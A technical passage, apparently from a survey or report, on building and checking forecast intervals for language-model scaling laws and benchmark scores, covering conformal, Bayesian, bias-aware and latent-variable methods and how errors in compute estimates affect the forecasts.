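Under exchangeability, an inaccurate σ̂ makes the interval widths less appropriate but leaves average coverage valid, provided that the forecaster estimates σ̂ without the calibration runs. The fit's residuals would understate the noise, so *Moment-Calibrated Conformal Prediction with Side Information* (2026) estimates σ̂ by cross-fitting. It divides the training data into five parts and computes the errors on each part from a curve fitted to the other four.

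Extrapolation makes the accuracy of σ̂ essential. Suppose the developer knows the curve exactly and has many calibration runs, but the noise rises from 0.030 at her largest pilot run to 0.068 at the target, as in the earlier example with constant noise in the loss. If σ̂ is right at every scale, the scaled errors have the same distribution everywhere, and the interval is valid at 10^22. If she assumes that the target is only as noisy as the largest pilot run, her 95% interval covers the target result about 61% of the time when the noise is normal.

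She could also scale the errors by √(1 + Σh_j²), the factor by which the least-squares forecast error grows with distance. In the straight-line example where coverage was about 70%, this would restore it to at least 95%. But the correction comes from least-squares theory, with the conformal step setting only the multiplier, and it requires the straight line to be the right model.

*SCALES* (2026) uses scaled conformal intervals with a nominal level of 90% for predicted language-model evaluation results. To test whether the intervals respond to unfamiliar inputs, it flips 20%, 40% or 60% of the yes-or-no features that describe an input. The intervals widen as more features are flipped, as they should. But the altered inputs have no true outcomes, so the test cannot show whether the intervals widen enough to maintain 90% coverage.

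### Coverage at a single scale

Even within the pilot range, conformal prediction does not guarantee coverage at each scale. Lei and Wasserman (2014) and Vovk (2012) proved that no method can guarantee this for every distribution while keeping the expected interval length finite. When scales vary continuously, probably no pilot run has exactly the scale of interest, so results at that scale could be very different without changing the pilot data.

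Confidence intervals for the expected value have a related problem. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) shows that if an interval has valid coverage for every distribution with bounded results and continuously varying scales, its average length cannot fall below a minimum that depends on the noise variance, however much data the forecaster collects. This is because the forecaster cannot tell from the data whether the variation is random noise or an expected value that jumps up and down between neighbouring scales.

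Tibshirani and colleagues describe a weaker, achievable guarantee. The forecaster chooses a scale in advance and asks for 90% average coverage in a neighbourhood around it, giving more weight to nearby calibration runs. A narrower neighbourhood brings the guarantee closer to coverage at the chosen scale but leaves fewer runs for calibration.

If the developer uses only a few fixed scales, she can calibrate each one separately. Nine calibration runs at 10^20 operations would give her a valid 90% interval for another run at 10^20, whatever the shape of the curve or the noise elsewhere. She would have to train nine models at 10^22, the scale she is trying to forecast, to get the same guarantee there.

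## Intervals that allow for more than one curve

Without runs near the target, the developer has to decide which curves she considers possible there. She can spread probability over several curves, assume that the slopes she has observed also limit the slopes further out, or set an explicit limit on how much the relation bends.

### Spreading belief over several curves

A Bayesian forecaster gives each possible curve a prior probability. After seeing the pilot results, she multiplies each curve's prior by the probability of those results under that curve, then rescales the products to sum to 1. Her forecast is the average of all the curves' forecasts, weighted by these posterior probabilities, so a credible interval taken from it accounts for uncertainty about the curve's shape.

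Suppose the developer thinks that either the straight line continues to 10^22 operations, or the exponent halves around 10^21, as in the earlier example, and the expected result is 0.205 higher. The break changes her pilot results by at most 0.0004, so they are practically as likely with a break as without one, and her posterior probability of a break is practically the same as her prior probability. The table shows the 95% credible interval for the expected result, measured from the straight-line forecast, when she knows the noise and has no prior preference for any height or slope.

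| Prior probability of a break | Credible interval | Coverage without a break | Coverage with a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.076 to +0.076 | 95% | 0.05% |
| 2% | −0.076 to +0.100 | 97% | 0.4% |
| 10% | −0.075 to +0.231 | 97% | 75% |
| 50% | −0.064 to +0.269 | 95% | 95% |

In every row, the prior-weighted average of the two coverages is 95%. *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters. 1. Bayesian approach* proves this in general. If we repeatedly draw a curve from the prior and then draw data from that curve, the interval contains the truth in 95% of all draws, because its posterior probability of containing the truth is 95% whatever the data. But coverage can be far lower for some curves. *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals* (2025) adds that unless the prior is uniform, coverage is above the nominal level for some true values and below it for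 others.

More data usually reduces the influence of the prior, and *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* notes that credible intervals typically have guaranteed coverage only in large samples. But extra pilot runs would hardly help here, because they barely change the probability of a break beyond 10^20.

### A network trained on artificial curves

Two curves are too few for a real forecast. Lee and colleagues use a prior over a much wider range of shapes, and a prior-data fitted network to do the Bayesian calculation. This is a transformer that learns to forecast from artificial datasets:

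1. Draw a curve that falls throughout, with up to three breaks, or one that falls, rises and falls again. Falling segments are either power laws that level off or power laws with a flat start. Rising segments are S-shaped.
2. Rescale each segment and add noise.
3. Cut the curve at some point and hide everything after the cut.
4. Train the network to give the hidden results as high a probability as possible.

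If training succeeds, the network's output approximates the Bayesian forecast under that prior. The researcher only has to generate curves from the prior, not calculate how probable each one is. Lee and colleagues trained on 1.6 million curves in about 2.6 hours on one graphics processor. The trained network forecasts a new curve in a single pass, without fitting any parameters.

They compared the network with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which samples many parameter settings roughly in proportion to their posterior probability. Each MCMC version used only one family of curves. The table shows results for the network and two of these versions on 324 real curves. Error is the root-mean-square error in the logarithm of the result. Log-likelihood is the average log probability density that a forecast gave to the actual results, so higher is better. Calibration error is the mean squared gap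 between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

| Real curves | Method | Error | Log-likelihood | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification (72) | Network | 0.028 | 3.33 | 0.051 |
| | MCMC, flat start | 0.042 | 3.02 | 0.038 |
| | MCMC, broken power law | 0.065 | 2.92 | 0.077 |
| Language tasks (44) | Network | 0.019 | 2.77 | 0.115 |
| | MCMC, flat start | 0.024 | 2.22 | 0.163 |
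| | MCMC, broken power law | 0.058 | 2.53 | 0.124 |
| Language-model training, ColPret (192) | Network | 0.027 | 2.79 | 0.062 |
| | MCMC, flat start | 0.042 | 1.79 | 0.117 |
| | MCMC, broken power law | 0.069 | 2.73 | 0.099 |
| Double descent (16) | Network | 0.034 | 2.57 | 0.083 |
| | MCMC, flat start | 0.093 | −0.26 | 0.194 |
| | MCMC, broken power law | 0.049 | 1.25 | 0.207 |

The network has the lowest error and the highest log-likelihood of the three methods on every group. On image classification, its log-likelihood is 0.31 higher than the flat-start MCMC's, so it assigns about 36% more probability density to the actual results. The flat-start MCMC is better calibrated on those curves, but the difference is smaller than the standard deviation of its calibration error across three repetitions, which is 0.053.

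The calibration errors can rank the methods, but they don't show how often a 90% interval contained the result. A mean squared gap of 0.062 corresponds to a typical gap of 25 percentage points, which would be poor if Lee and colleagues pooled all the curves before counting. If they instead calculated the error for each curve and then averaged, much of it could be due to chance. Calculated that way, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an average error of 1/6, or 0.167, if her errors within each curve were perfectly correlated.

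*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) does report a coverage rate for another learned forecaster, which predicts benchmark accuracy later in a training run. Its 10th-to-90th percentile intervals contained 77.6% of outcomes, close to the nominal 80%. This too is an average, and it doesn't show coverage for the longest forecasts.

Lee and colleagues also retrained the network with narrower priors, which shows the effect of allowing more curve shapes. Adding breaks and rising segments to the prior raised the log-likelihood from 2.90 to 3.33 on image classification and from 1.20 to 2.57 on double descent. On the language tasks, the log-likelihood fell from 2.92 to 2.77 and the error rose from 0.015 to 0.019. Lee and colleagues attribute the worse language results to the simplicity of those curves. A prior that includes complicated shapes leaves less probability for simple ones.

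### What the prior leaves out

The prior handles unequal noise poorly because it doesn't tie the noise to the scale of a run. Lee and colleagues draw ln σ from a normal distribution with mean −4 and variance 1, so the median noise is about 0.018 for results that mostly lie between 0 and 1. The MCMC versions also assume one noise level for the whole curve.

A Bayesian model that assumes equal noise has the same problem as the textbook interval. For a straight line with flat priors on the height, the slope and ln σ, the credible interval for the expected result is the textbook confidence interval. If the developer's largest run is three times as noisy as the others, the interval's coverage is therefore 92% with five runs and 84% with many repeats. If she uses a prior-data fitted network, she could fix this by retraining it on artificial curves whose noise varies with scale, provided she has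 a realistic model of that variation.

A more serious limitation is that Lee and colleagues exclude new breaks after a decline. They do this through where they cut each curve. If a curve only falls, the cut always comes in its last segment, and if it falls, rises and falls again, the cut never comes in the first segment. For a forecaster whose results are still falling, this amounts to giving a new break a prior probability of zero, as in the first row of the two-curve table.

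Such a break is the surprise a developer has most reason to fear, since she is likely to pay for a large run because her pilot losses are still falling. Lee and colleagues show a double-descent curve where the network was given only the first decline and failed to predict the rise that followed. An interval with a stated coverage of 90% should allow for such cases, even if nobody can predict them. To do this, a forecaster could place some cuts before a break and choose the break rate from published curves. The wider intervals would score worse on average log-likelihood if few test curves break after the cut.

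The tests may also overstate the network's performance. Lee and colleagues adjusted the prior by hand until its curves looked like real ones from various domains, so the network's success on similar curves is weaker evidence that it will work for new kinds of models. According to *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026), a network's implicit prior can systematically distort its results when the prior differs from the true process.

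More data may not correct the distortion. *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Nagler, 2023) shows that a network's variance vanishes if each observation's influence shrinks as data are added, but its bias vanishes only if the network relies on observations near the point it is predicting. The transformers currently used ensure only the first condition. Even a better architecture could not meet the second in extrapolation, because no observations are nearby.

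### Bounds from the observed slopes

The derivative assumption of Pfister and Bühlmann avoids the need for a prior. Let s_min and s_max be the smallest and largest slopes over the observed scales, which the assumption treats as limits at every scale. For a target u beyond the data, every observed scale x₀ gives a limit on the curve, and the method keeps the tightest:

upper bound = min over x₀ of [g*(x₀) + s_max·(u − x₀)]

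lower bound = max over x₀ of [g*(x₀) + s_min·(u − x₀)]

Within the observed range, the two bounds coincide with the curve. The version for second derivatives uses the slope at x₀ and adds the most extreme curvature, multiplied by (u − x₀)²/2. Pfister and Bühlmann suggest an extrapolation score, which is the gap between the bounds divided by the standard deviation of the noise. In the earlier example with the slight bend, the bounds at 10^22 are 0.08 apart and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, so the score is 4. The score correctly indicates that uncertainty about the curve's shape exceeds the noise, even though the true value lies outside the bounds.

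Applying the method to quantiles instead of the expected result gives a prediction interval. A 95% interval runs from the lower bound for the 2.5% quantile to the upper bound for the 97.5% quantile, so it can widen when noise grows with scale. In the earlier case, the developer's noise rises from 0.030 at her largest pilot run to 0.068 at the target. If she knew both quantile curves exactly up to 10^20, bounds from their slopes would give 88% coverage at 10^22, and bounds from their second derivatives would give 94%. Assuming that the noise stays at 0.030 would give 61% coverage.

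She would need far more than five runs to estimate those quantiles. The guarantee for estimated bounds holds only in large samples, and the paper's simulations use 100 to 1,600 observations. Starting from a fitted straight line would not help, because its slope is the same everywhere, so the two bounds would coincide at every target.

Pfister and Bühlmann tested 80% prediction intervals on two biological datasets. They predicted the dry mass of a tree's foliage from the area of its crown, and the age of abalone (sea snails) from their size, weight and sex. They compared quantile regression forests, quantile neural networks and conformalized versions of both with extrapolation-aware versions of the same four methods. They divided each dataset into eight parts and predicted each part from the other seven.

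All the methods had good coverage when the data were divided at random. When the data were divided by crown area or length, the standard intervals had too little coverage on only some parts, and the extrapolation-aware intervals kept their coverage there. Outside the data, standard forests continue at a constant level, while standard neural networks continue roughly in a straight line. After the adjustment, their forecasts became similar.

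These extrapolations are much easier than the developer's, because six of the eight parts are gaps in the middle of the data and only the first and last lie beyond all the other data. Pfister and Bühlmann take the preserved coverage as evidence that the derivative assumption holds on both datasets, but acknowledge that any guarantee for extrapolation must depend on "uncheckable conditions".

### Allowing for the worst bias

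In *Optimal inference in a class of regression models*, the econometricians Armstrong and Kolesár (2015) derive intervals under the assumption that the true curve belongs to a known convex set, such as all curves whose second derivative stays within a fixed numerical limit. Their finite-sample results require independent normal noise with known variances, which can differ between observations. The theory applies to any quantity that depends linearly on the curve, including its value at points beyond the data.

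Let B be the largest bias that any curve in the set can cause in the forecast, and let se be √(Σh_j²σ_j²), the forecast's standard error. A simple interval with at least 95% coverage for every curve in the set is

ĝ(u*) ± (B + 1.96·se).

This is wider than necessary because the bias cannot be large in both directions at once. The sharper version is

ĝ(u*) ± se·cv(B/se),

where cv(t) is the 95th percentile of the absolute value of a normal variable with mean t and variance 1.

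For the developer, a curvature limit of 0.01 means that the second derivative lies between −0.02 and 0.02. The earlier calculation for a parabola at this limit gives B = 0.085. No other curve within the limit produces a larger error, because upward bending at any scale between 10^18 and 10^22 shifts the forecast error in the same direction. The simple allowance therefore adds 0.085 to each side of her confidence interval. When she knows the noise, this widens the interval from ±0.076 to ±0.161, whereas the sharper formula gives the ±0.149 found earlier.

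| Curvature limit | Largest bias B | Simple interval | Sharper interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ±0.076 | ±0.076 |
| 0.005 | 0.043 | ±0.119 | ±0.107 |
| 0.01 | 0.085 | ±0.161 | ±0.149 |
| 0.02 | 0.170 | ±0.246 | ±0.234 |

The simple version also works when she estimates the noise from her residuals. If her estimate is 0.02, she adds B to the textbook half-width of 0.124 and gets ±0.209. Curvature can only make the residuals larger on average, so coverage stays at or above 95%. If she knows that her largest run has noise of 0.06 and the others 0.02, the sharper interval is ±0.23. If she knows that every run has noise of 0.02, the sharper interval for the result of a new run is ±0.157.

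Armstrong and Kolesár also choose the forecast weights that make the interval as short as possible. In this example, that interval is ±0.147, only about 2% shorter than the least-squares interval, so there is little reason to switch.

*Local Asymptotic Power of Honest Confidence Intervals* (Freeman, 2026) examines how this protection limits what an interval can rule out. An interval that allows for a fixed bias does not shrink to zero width as data accumulate. However many seeds the developer runs at the same scales, the interval around the straight-line forecast would never be narrower than ±0.085. Curvature between 10^20 and 10^22 accounts for 0.04 of that, which no analysis of runs up to 10^20 can remove. Freeman recommends reporting twice the bias limit as a "dead zone". In the example this is 0.17, so the developer can't count on ruling out excess-loss values less than about 18% above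 the true one.

For more distant forecasts, the bias allowance makes up most of the interval. At 10^24 operations, B is 0.245 and the sharper interval is ±0.35. *Bias-robust causal inference for panel data* (2026) reports intervals that are almost entirely bias allowance, and uses the simple formula because the sharper one would not change any conclusion.

### Choosing the limit

The developer cannot take the curvature limit from her pilot runs, because data can show that a limit is too low but never that it is high enough (*Inference in Regression Discontinuity Designs with a Discrete Running Variable*, 2016). Armstrong and Kolesár prove that using the data to choose a smaller limit cannot shorten the interval much without losing coverage for some curves that the original limit allows. In *Simple and Honest Confidence Intervals in Nonparametric Regression* (2016), they add that methods which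 seem to avoid choosing a limit rely on one implicitly. They reanalysed a study which had found that help with applying for Head Start, an American preschool programme, had a large effect on child mortality. The uncertainty was much larger than originally reported, unless they assumed that the true relation was almost straight.

*Inference in Regression Discontinuity Designs with a Discrete Running Variable* gives a rule that makes the limit easier to judge. If the second derivative never exceeds the limit K in size, the curve departs from a straight line between two of its points by at most K·d²/8, where d is the distance between them. With K = 0.02, this bound is 0.01 over the developer's pilot range and 0.04 between 10^18 and 10^22. She could check how far earlier model families departed from a straight line over four orders of magnitude, then report intervals for several plausible limits.

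A curvature limit is a poor way to allow for breaks. When the exponent halves around 10^21 in the earlier example, the second derivative peaks at about 0.24, twelve times the limit of 0.02. Allowing that much curvature at every scale would raise B to about 1.0, making the interval too wide to be useful. She could instead assume that the line is straight up to 10^20 and that the exponent may then fall by up to half. The worst case is an immediate halving, which raises the log excess loss at 10^22 by 0.41. Since this bias can only raise the loss, her 95% interval for the expected log excess loss would run from 0.064 below the forecast to 0.474 above it. In terms of excess loss, that is 6% below to 61% above.

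## Interval forecasts of benchmark scores and their record

The developer may care less about her large model's loss than about how well it performs tasks, such as what share of programming problems it will solve. Forecast intervals are harder to construct for benchmark scores than for losses, because scores have a floor and a ceiling and because forecasters often predict them in two steps, from compute to loss and then from loss to score.

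### Floors and ceilings

A model that guesses on a four-choice test scores about 25%, and no model can score above 100%. The trend between these scores is usually S-shaped. Pilot models that score near 25% therefore provide little information about how steeply scores will rise, and those on the steep part provide little about where scores will level off.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, remove the floor by rescaling. If Q is a model's accuracy and Q_random is the accuracy of guessing, they calculate

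Q′ = (Q − Q_random)/(1 − Q_random)

and fit −ln Q′ = A·C^(−α). They use only runs that score at least five points above chance, because weaker results are noisier. This may introduce a small bias. A model near the cut-off is more likely to stay in the sample if luck raised its score, so the weak end of the trend looks better than it is and the fitted curve is too flat.

The main formula of Krajewski and colleagues approaches 100%, but many benchmarks have a lower ceiling. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, about 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating. A forecast interval of 95% to 98% on MMLU would then almost certainly miss the actual score. Krajewski and colleagues also give a version with a lower ceiling, but estimating that ceiling from weak pilot models raises the same difficulty as estimating the irreducible loss.

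### How errors combine in two steps

Suppose the developer's benchmark has open-ended questions, so guessing scores zero. The log-odds of the score rise by 1.5 for each drop of 1 in Y, the logarithm of the excess loss. With a compute exponent of 0.178, her pilot scores could rise from 8% to 23%. The expected score at 10^22 operations would then be 50%. Individual scores scatter around this relation with a standard deviation of 0.1 in log-odds, which is 2.5 points at a score of 50%.

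Write Z* for the log-odds of the new model's score, G for the true relation between Y and the log-odds, and Ĝ for the relation she fits. Her forecast is Ĝ(ĝ(u*)), and its error is

Z* − Ĝ(ĝ(u*)) = (Z* − G(Y*)) + (G(Y*) − G(ĝ(u*))) + (G(ĝ(u*)) − Ĝ(ĝ(u*))).

The terms are the scatter of the new score, the error in the forecast loss, and the error in the fitted relation between loss and score. If both relations are straight lines and the noise terms are independent, the variances approximately add up:

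| Source of error | Standard deviation in log-odds | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Scatter of the new score | 0.100 | 19% |
| Forecast of the loss | 0.066 | 8% |
| Fitted relation between loss and score | 0.195 | 73% |
| Total | 0.229 | 100% |

With known noise, her 95% prediction interval is ±0.45 in log-odds, or 39% to 61%. Around a forecast of 95%, the same interval would run from 92% to 97%. If she converted only the uncertainty in the loss into a score, she would report 47% to 53%, which would contain the result only 43% of the time.

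Krajewski and colleagues argue that the two-step method compounds errors and therefore predicts less accurately than a direct fit from compute to score. But in this example, a direct fit to the same five runs also has a standard deviation of 0.229, because the noise in each loss also affects the score. The compounding they describe is more likely to come from extra parameters, a poor intermediate measure or a wrong curve.

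Biases can compound more than noise because biases of the same sign add directly. The slight bend from the earlier example makes the developer's forecast of Y 0.085 too low, which raises the forecast log-odds by 0.13. If the fitted relation between loss and score also overestimates the log-odds by 0.20 at the target, the total bias is 0.33, and the interval's coverage falls to about 70%.

A second step fitted to many other models with scores around 50% would narrow the developer's interval to between 44% and 56%, if her model follows the same relation. It may not. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that models with identical pretraining loss can perform very differently on tasks.

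*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* measures the error of the second step, predicting benchmark scores from loss. It gave an S-shaped curve the true loss at every later checkpoint, so none of the error came from forecasting loss. The predicted scores were still off by 3.56 points on average across 66 tasks. The paper's neural network had an average error of 1.99 points without using the later losses. The S-shaped curve's error was about four times as large for model families outside the fitted data as for new random seeds.

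### How often scores follow a trend

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that related scores to pretraining loss. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks (39%), following a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores worsened with scale, changed direction, were very noisy, showed no trend or suddenly jumped.

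If scores are only noisy, an interval can be valid but too wide to be useful, whereas if they change direction or jump at scales beyond the pilot runs, it can be narrow and wrong. The 39% is the share of tasks that followed a trend and doesn't show how often an interval would have contained the result.

The trend also depended on experimental details. Two studies tested models on CommonsenseQA, a set of common-sense questions, but one used fewer answer choices and differed in other details. Scores changed direction in one study and followed a clean trend in the other. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie and colleagues recommend checking for a trend in each new setting. They caution that their data come from only two projects and that better methods may make scores more predictable.

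Krajewski and colleagues' paper is partly a reply to this result. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, fitted curves to runs with 3 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^21 operations, and predicted the accuracy of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The table gives the average absolute error, in percentage points, of their power law and a broken power law on six of their 12 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Power law | Broken power law |
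|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| HellaSwag | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| TriviaQA | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| GSM8K | 5.6 | 8.1 |
| HumanEval | 1.7 | 2.9 |

Across all 12 benchmarks, the average errors were 2.0 and 2.5 points, and each curve did better on six. These results show that scores can be predictable when one team keeps the architecture, data mixture and ratio of tokens to parameters fixed. They don't contradict the finding that trends change between settings. The largest extrapolation was also much shorter than the developer's factor of 100. The paper compares point forecasts, so it provides no coverage rate.

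Forecasters also predict how often a model succeeds at least once in k attempts, commonly by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the success rate against the logarithm of k. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, point out that the estimates for different k have unequal variances and dependent errors, because they come from the same samples. A least-squares interval is therefore unjustified even if the true relationship is a straight line. The researchers instead model how difficulty varies across problems with a beta distribution, a flexible distribution for values between 0 and 1. Their forecasts were closer than the straight-line forecasts to success rates measured with 10,000 attempts per problem.

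### Intervals from many model families

*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* builds intervals from the public scores of many models. It assumes that four unobserved skills explain a model's scores on 12 benchmarks. The skills of model i in family l are

θ_i = α_l + βᵀx_i.

The vector x_i contains the logarithms of the parameter count and the training token count, and the product of these two logarithms. The matrix β describes how skills grow with these quantities, and α_l is a family effect, which allows models in one family to be consistently better than models of the same size in another.

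The score on benchmark j follows a beta distribution with mean

μ = γ_j + (1 − γ_j)/(1 + e^(−η)), where η = λ_jᵀθ_i + b_j.

Here γ_j is the score from guessing, λ_j determines how much each skill matters, and b_j reflects how easy the benchmark is. The variance is

μ(1 − μ)/(1 + φ_j),

which is the earlier formula for noise from a finite number of questions, with 1 + φ_j in place of that number. If φ_j is 99, the standard deviation is 5 points at a mean of 50% and 3 points at 90%. On a benchmark with 1,000 questions, the same φ_j would mean that about 90% of the variance comes from something other than the number of questions.

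To forecast a score, the method repeats three steps:

1. Draw the model's parameters from their estimated sampling distribution.
2. Draw the family effect from its posterior distribution, given the scores of other models in the family.
3. Draw a score from the resulting beta distribution.

The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the simulated scores form the 95% prediction interval. The interval accounts for parameter error, uncertainty about the family and the scatter of individual scores, and it stays between 0% and 100%. The mean can approach 100%, so the model doesn't allow for a lower ceiling caused by faulty questions.

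The data cover 285 models from 170 families. In a comparison of point forecasts, a law based on compute alone had an average error of 14.2 points, and the four-skill model had an average error of 7.1. A compute law with a separate intercept for each family had the lowest error, 4.8 points, which suggests that differences between families matter more than the detailed structure of skills.

To test the intervals, the researchers withheld models such as Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B but kept smaller models from the same families. They report that "nearly all" of the 95% intervals contained the observed score but give no count, so readers cannot compare the actual coverage with 95%. Most intervals were narrow, but those for GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MuSR (reasoning about short stories) were wide. Scores on both benchmarks had no clear relation to model size. When the researchers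 let φ_j vary with model size and training data, some intervals narrowed and others widened.

These tests were also easier than the developer's task. Their fitting data included models of similar size from other families, whereas she wants to forecast 100 times beyond her largest run.

The theoretical guarantee requires the number of families to grow without limit and the model to be correct. It also requires the families to be independent, but fine-tuned versions are counted as separate families in the data, and many are variants of the same Llama or Gemma model. The 170 families therefore contain less information than 170 independent ones would.

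Even in simulations where the model was correct, some 95% confidence intervals for its parameters contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. Coverage was between 91% and 100% for the effects of size and data, but for one of the b_j it fell from 90% with 100 families to 73% with 150 and 53% with 200. The researchers suggest that computational difficulty may be responsible. Coverage that worsens with more data usually indicates a bias that shrinks more slowly than the interval.

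### Upper limits on attainable scores

A developer who has yet to choose a post-training method may want to know how high her score could reasonably get. Post-training is the further training, such as instruction tuning, that follows the main run. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimate the score that 98% of post-trained models at a given compute do not exceed. They fit the S-shaped curve

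q(u) = y₀ + H/(1 + e^(−(a + bu))),

where y₀ is the lower limit, H is the height of the rise, and b is at least zero.

The fit uses a smoothed version of the pinball loss because least squares would estimate the average score. The loss is 0.98 times the distance from the curve for a score above it and 0.02 times the distance for a score below it, so about 2% of scores lie above the fitted curve. The curve is a one-sided limit for a population of models and does not give a range for one model's score.

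Zhang and colleagues divided a public leaderboard into four periods, fitted a curve to each of the first three and tested each curve on the following period. Coverage is the share of later models at or below the curve, and the coverage error is that share minus 98%. The table also gives the estimated limit for models with 10^24 operations of pretraining compute.

| Benchmark | Coverage error in later periods | Estimated limit at 10^24 |
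|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | within ±2 points | 70.0% |
| GPQA | within ±2 points | 42.4% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version of MMLU) | within ±2 points | 56.3% |
| MuSR | within ±2 points | 53.5% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | coverage somewhat too low | 82.8% |
| MATH Level 5 (hardest problems in MATH) | coverage too low, mainly in the earliest test | 53.9% |

An error of two points is large when only 2% of models should exceed the limit, because the actual share could be anywhere from zero to 4%. The error averaged 2.2 points across benchmarks and periods, compared with 3.6 for a constant limit that ignores compute.

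The number of models also overstates how much information about compute the curve is based on, because all variants of a base model have the same pretraining compute. In the last period, more than 1,100 models came from 17 base models.

The failure on MATH shows how quickly a limit can become outdated. In a separate fit using model size and release date, the 98% limit on MATH for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end, while the limit on MMLU-Pro rose from 15% to 52%. Zhang and colleagues also evaluated about 2,400 other models released between April 2024 and March 2026. The earlier curves still lay above the best scores on most benchmarks, with MATH again the main exception.

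All the tests from one period to the next stayed within the compute range the two periods shared. They show how well a limit holds under new training methods, but provide no evidence about coverage at a larger scale.

### Errors in the compute estimates

A developer knows how much compute its own training runs used, but someone comparing models from different companies often has to estimate it. Anthropic says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that public estimates of its Claude models' training compute have typically been too high. The effect of errors in these estimates on a forecast depends on whether they are random or systematic.

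Random errors flatten the fitted trend. If the true values of u have variance V and independent estimation errors have variance ω², the slope from a large sample is approximately

true slope × V/(V + ω²).

Suppose an outside analyst has many runs spread over the same scales as the developer's five, so V = 0.5. If the estimates are typically off by a factor of two, ω is 0.3 and the slope shrinks by 15%. With the exponent of 0.178, the forecast at 10^22 operations is 0.19 too high, which overstates the excess loss by 21%.

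The compute errors also make the results scatter more around the line, which widens the prediction interval to about ±0.23, so it would still usually contain the result at 10^22. At 10^23, the bias grows to 0.25, and the interval would contain the result only about one time in nine.

If the analyst knows ω, she can correct the slope by dividing it by V/(V + ω²). But the uncorrected, flatter line is better for predicting another model from the same range if her estimate of its compute is equally poor.

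A constant bias in the compute estimates shifts the curve without changing its slope. If the analyst's estimates are twice the true value for every model, including the target, the errors cancel and the forecast is right. But if the developer reads the analyst's curve at her own, correctly measured compute, the forecast excess loss is 13% too high. A benchmark curve would similarly understate the score she can expect from her budget.

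The bias may affect only some models, for example if companies publish the compute of their small models but not of their largest. If the estimate for the largest of the five runs is twice the true value and the others are exact, the fitted slope is 12% too shallow and the forecast excess loss at 10^22 is 18% too high. This forecast error is larger than if all five estimates were doubled. Anthropic's statement gives the usual direction of the error for Claude models, but to correct a forecast, an analyst would also need to know the error's size and how it varies between models.

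### Forecasts by date and time horizons

Release dates are easier to observe than compute. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six forecasting methods on past data, including direct forecasts from compute or release date and two-step forecasts. Apollo Research's summary of the study describes a forecast that uses release date to predict a rating based on human preferences, then uses that rating to predict scores on software, cybersecurity and AI research tasks. The forecast has a low and a high version, which assume different amounts of effort on the tools and prompts around the model. Because the gap between the versions reflects these assumptions, it has no nominal coverage.

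METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. It records how long tasks take human professionals, then fits an S-shaped curve to each model's success rate against the logarithm of that time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. To get a confidence interval, METR resamples groups of related tasks, then tasks within each group, then attempts at each task, and recalculates the horizon from each complete resample. Resampling whole groups takes into account that a model good at one task is often good at similar ones.

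This interval accounts for which tasks happened to be in the test, but not for the possibility that the tasks differ systematically from real work. A forum post, *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence*, objects that METR's longer tasks also tend to need more specialised knowledge. If so, the horizon would mix task length with other kinds of difficulty, and resampling the same tasks could not separate them.

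Errors in the human times have similar effects to errors in compute. If all the times are 20% too long, so is the horizon. Random errors flatten the success curve and push the estimated horizon away from the average task length. With the 15% flattening from the compute example, a true horizon of four times the average length would be estimated as about five times. Resampling would not reveal this either.

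An interval for a model's current horizon also doesn't account for changes in the trend. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that growth in METR's time horizon accelerated by 40% in October 2024. The best score on Epoch's capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the previous two. Epoch notes that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning.

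Extrapolations at the earlier pace were therefore too low. If the horizon had been doubling every seven months, a 40% acceleration lasting two years would make it 2.6 times as long as the old trend predicted. Forecasts fitted to the faster trend could also have been too low. METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.
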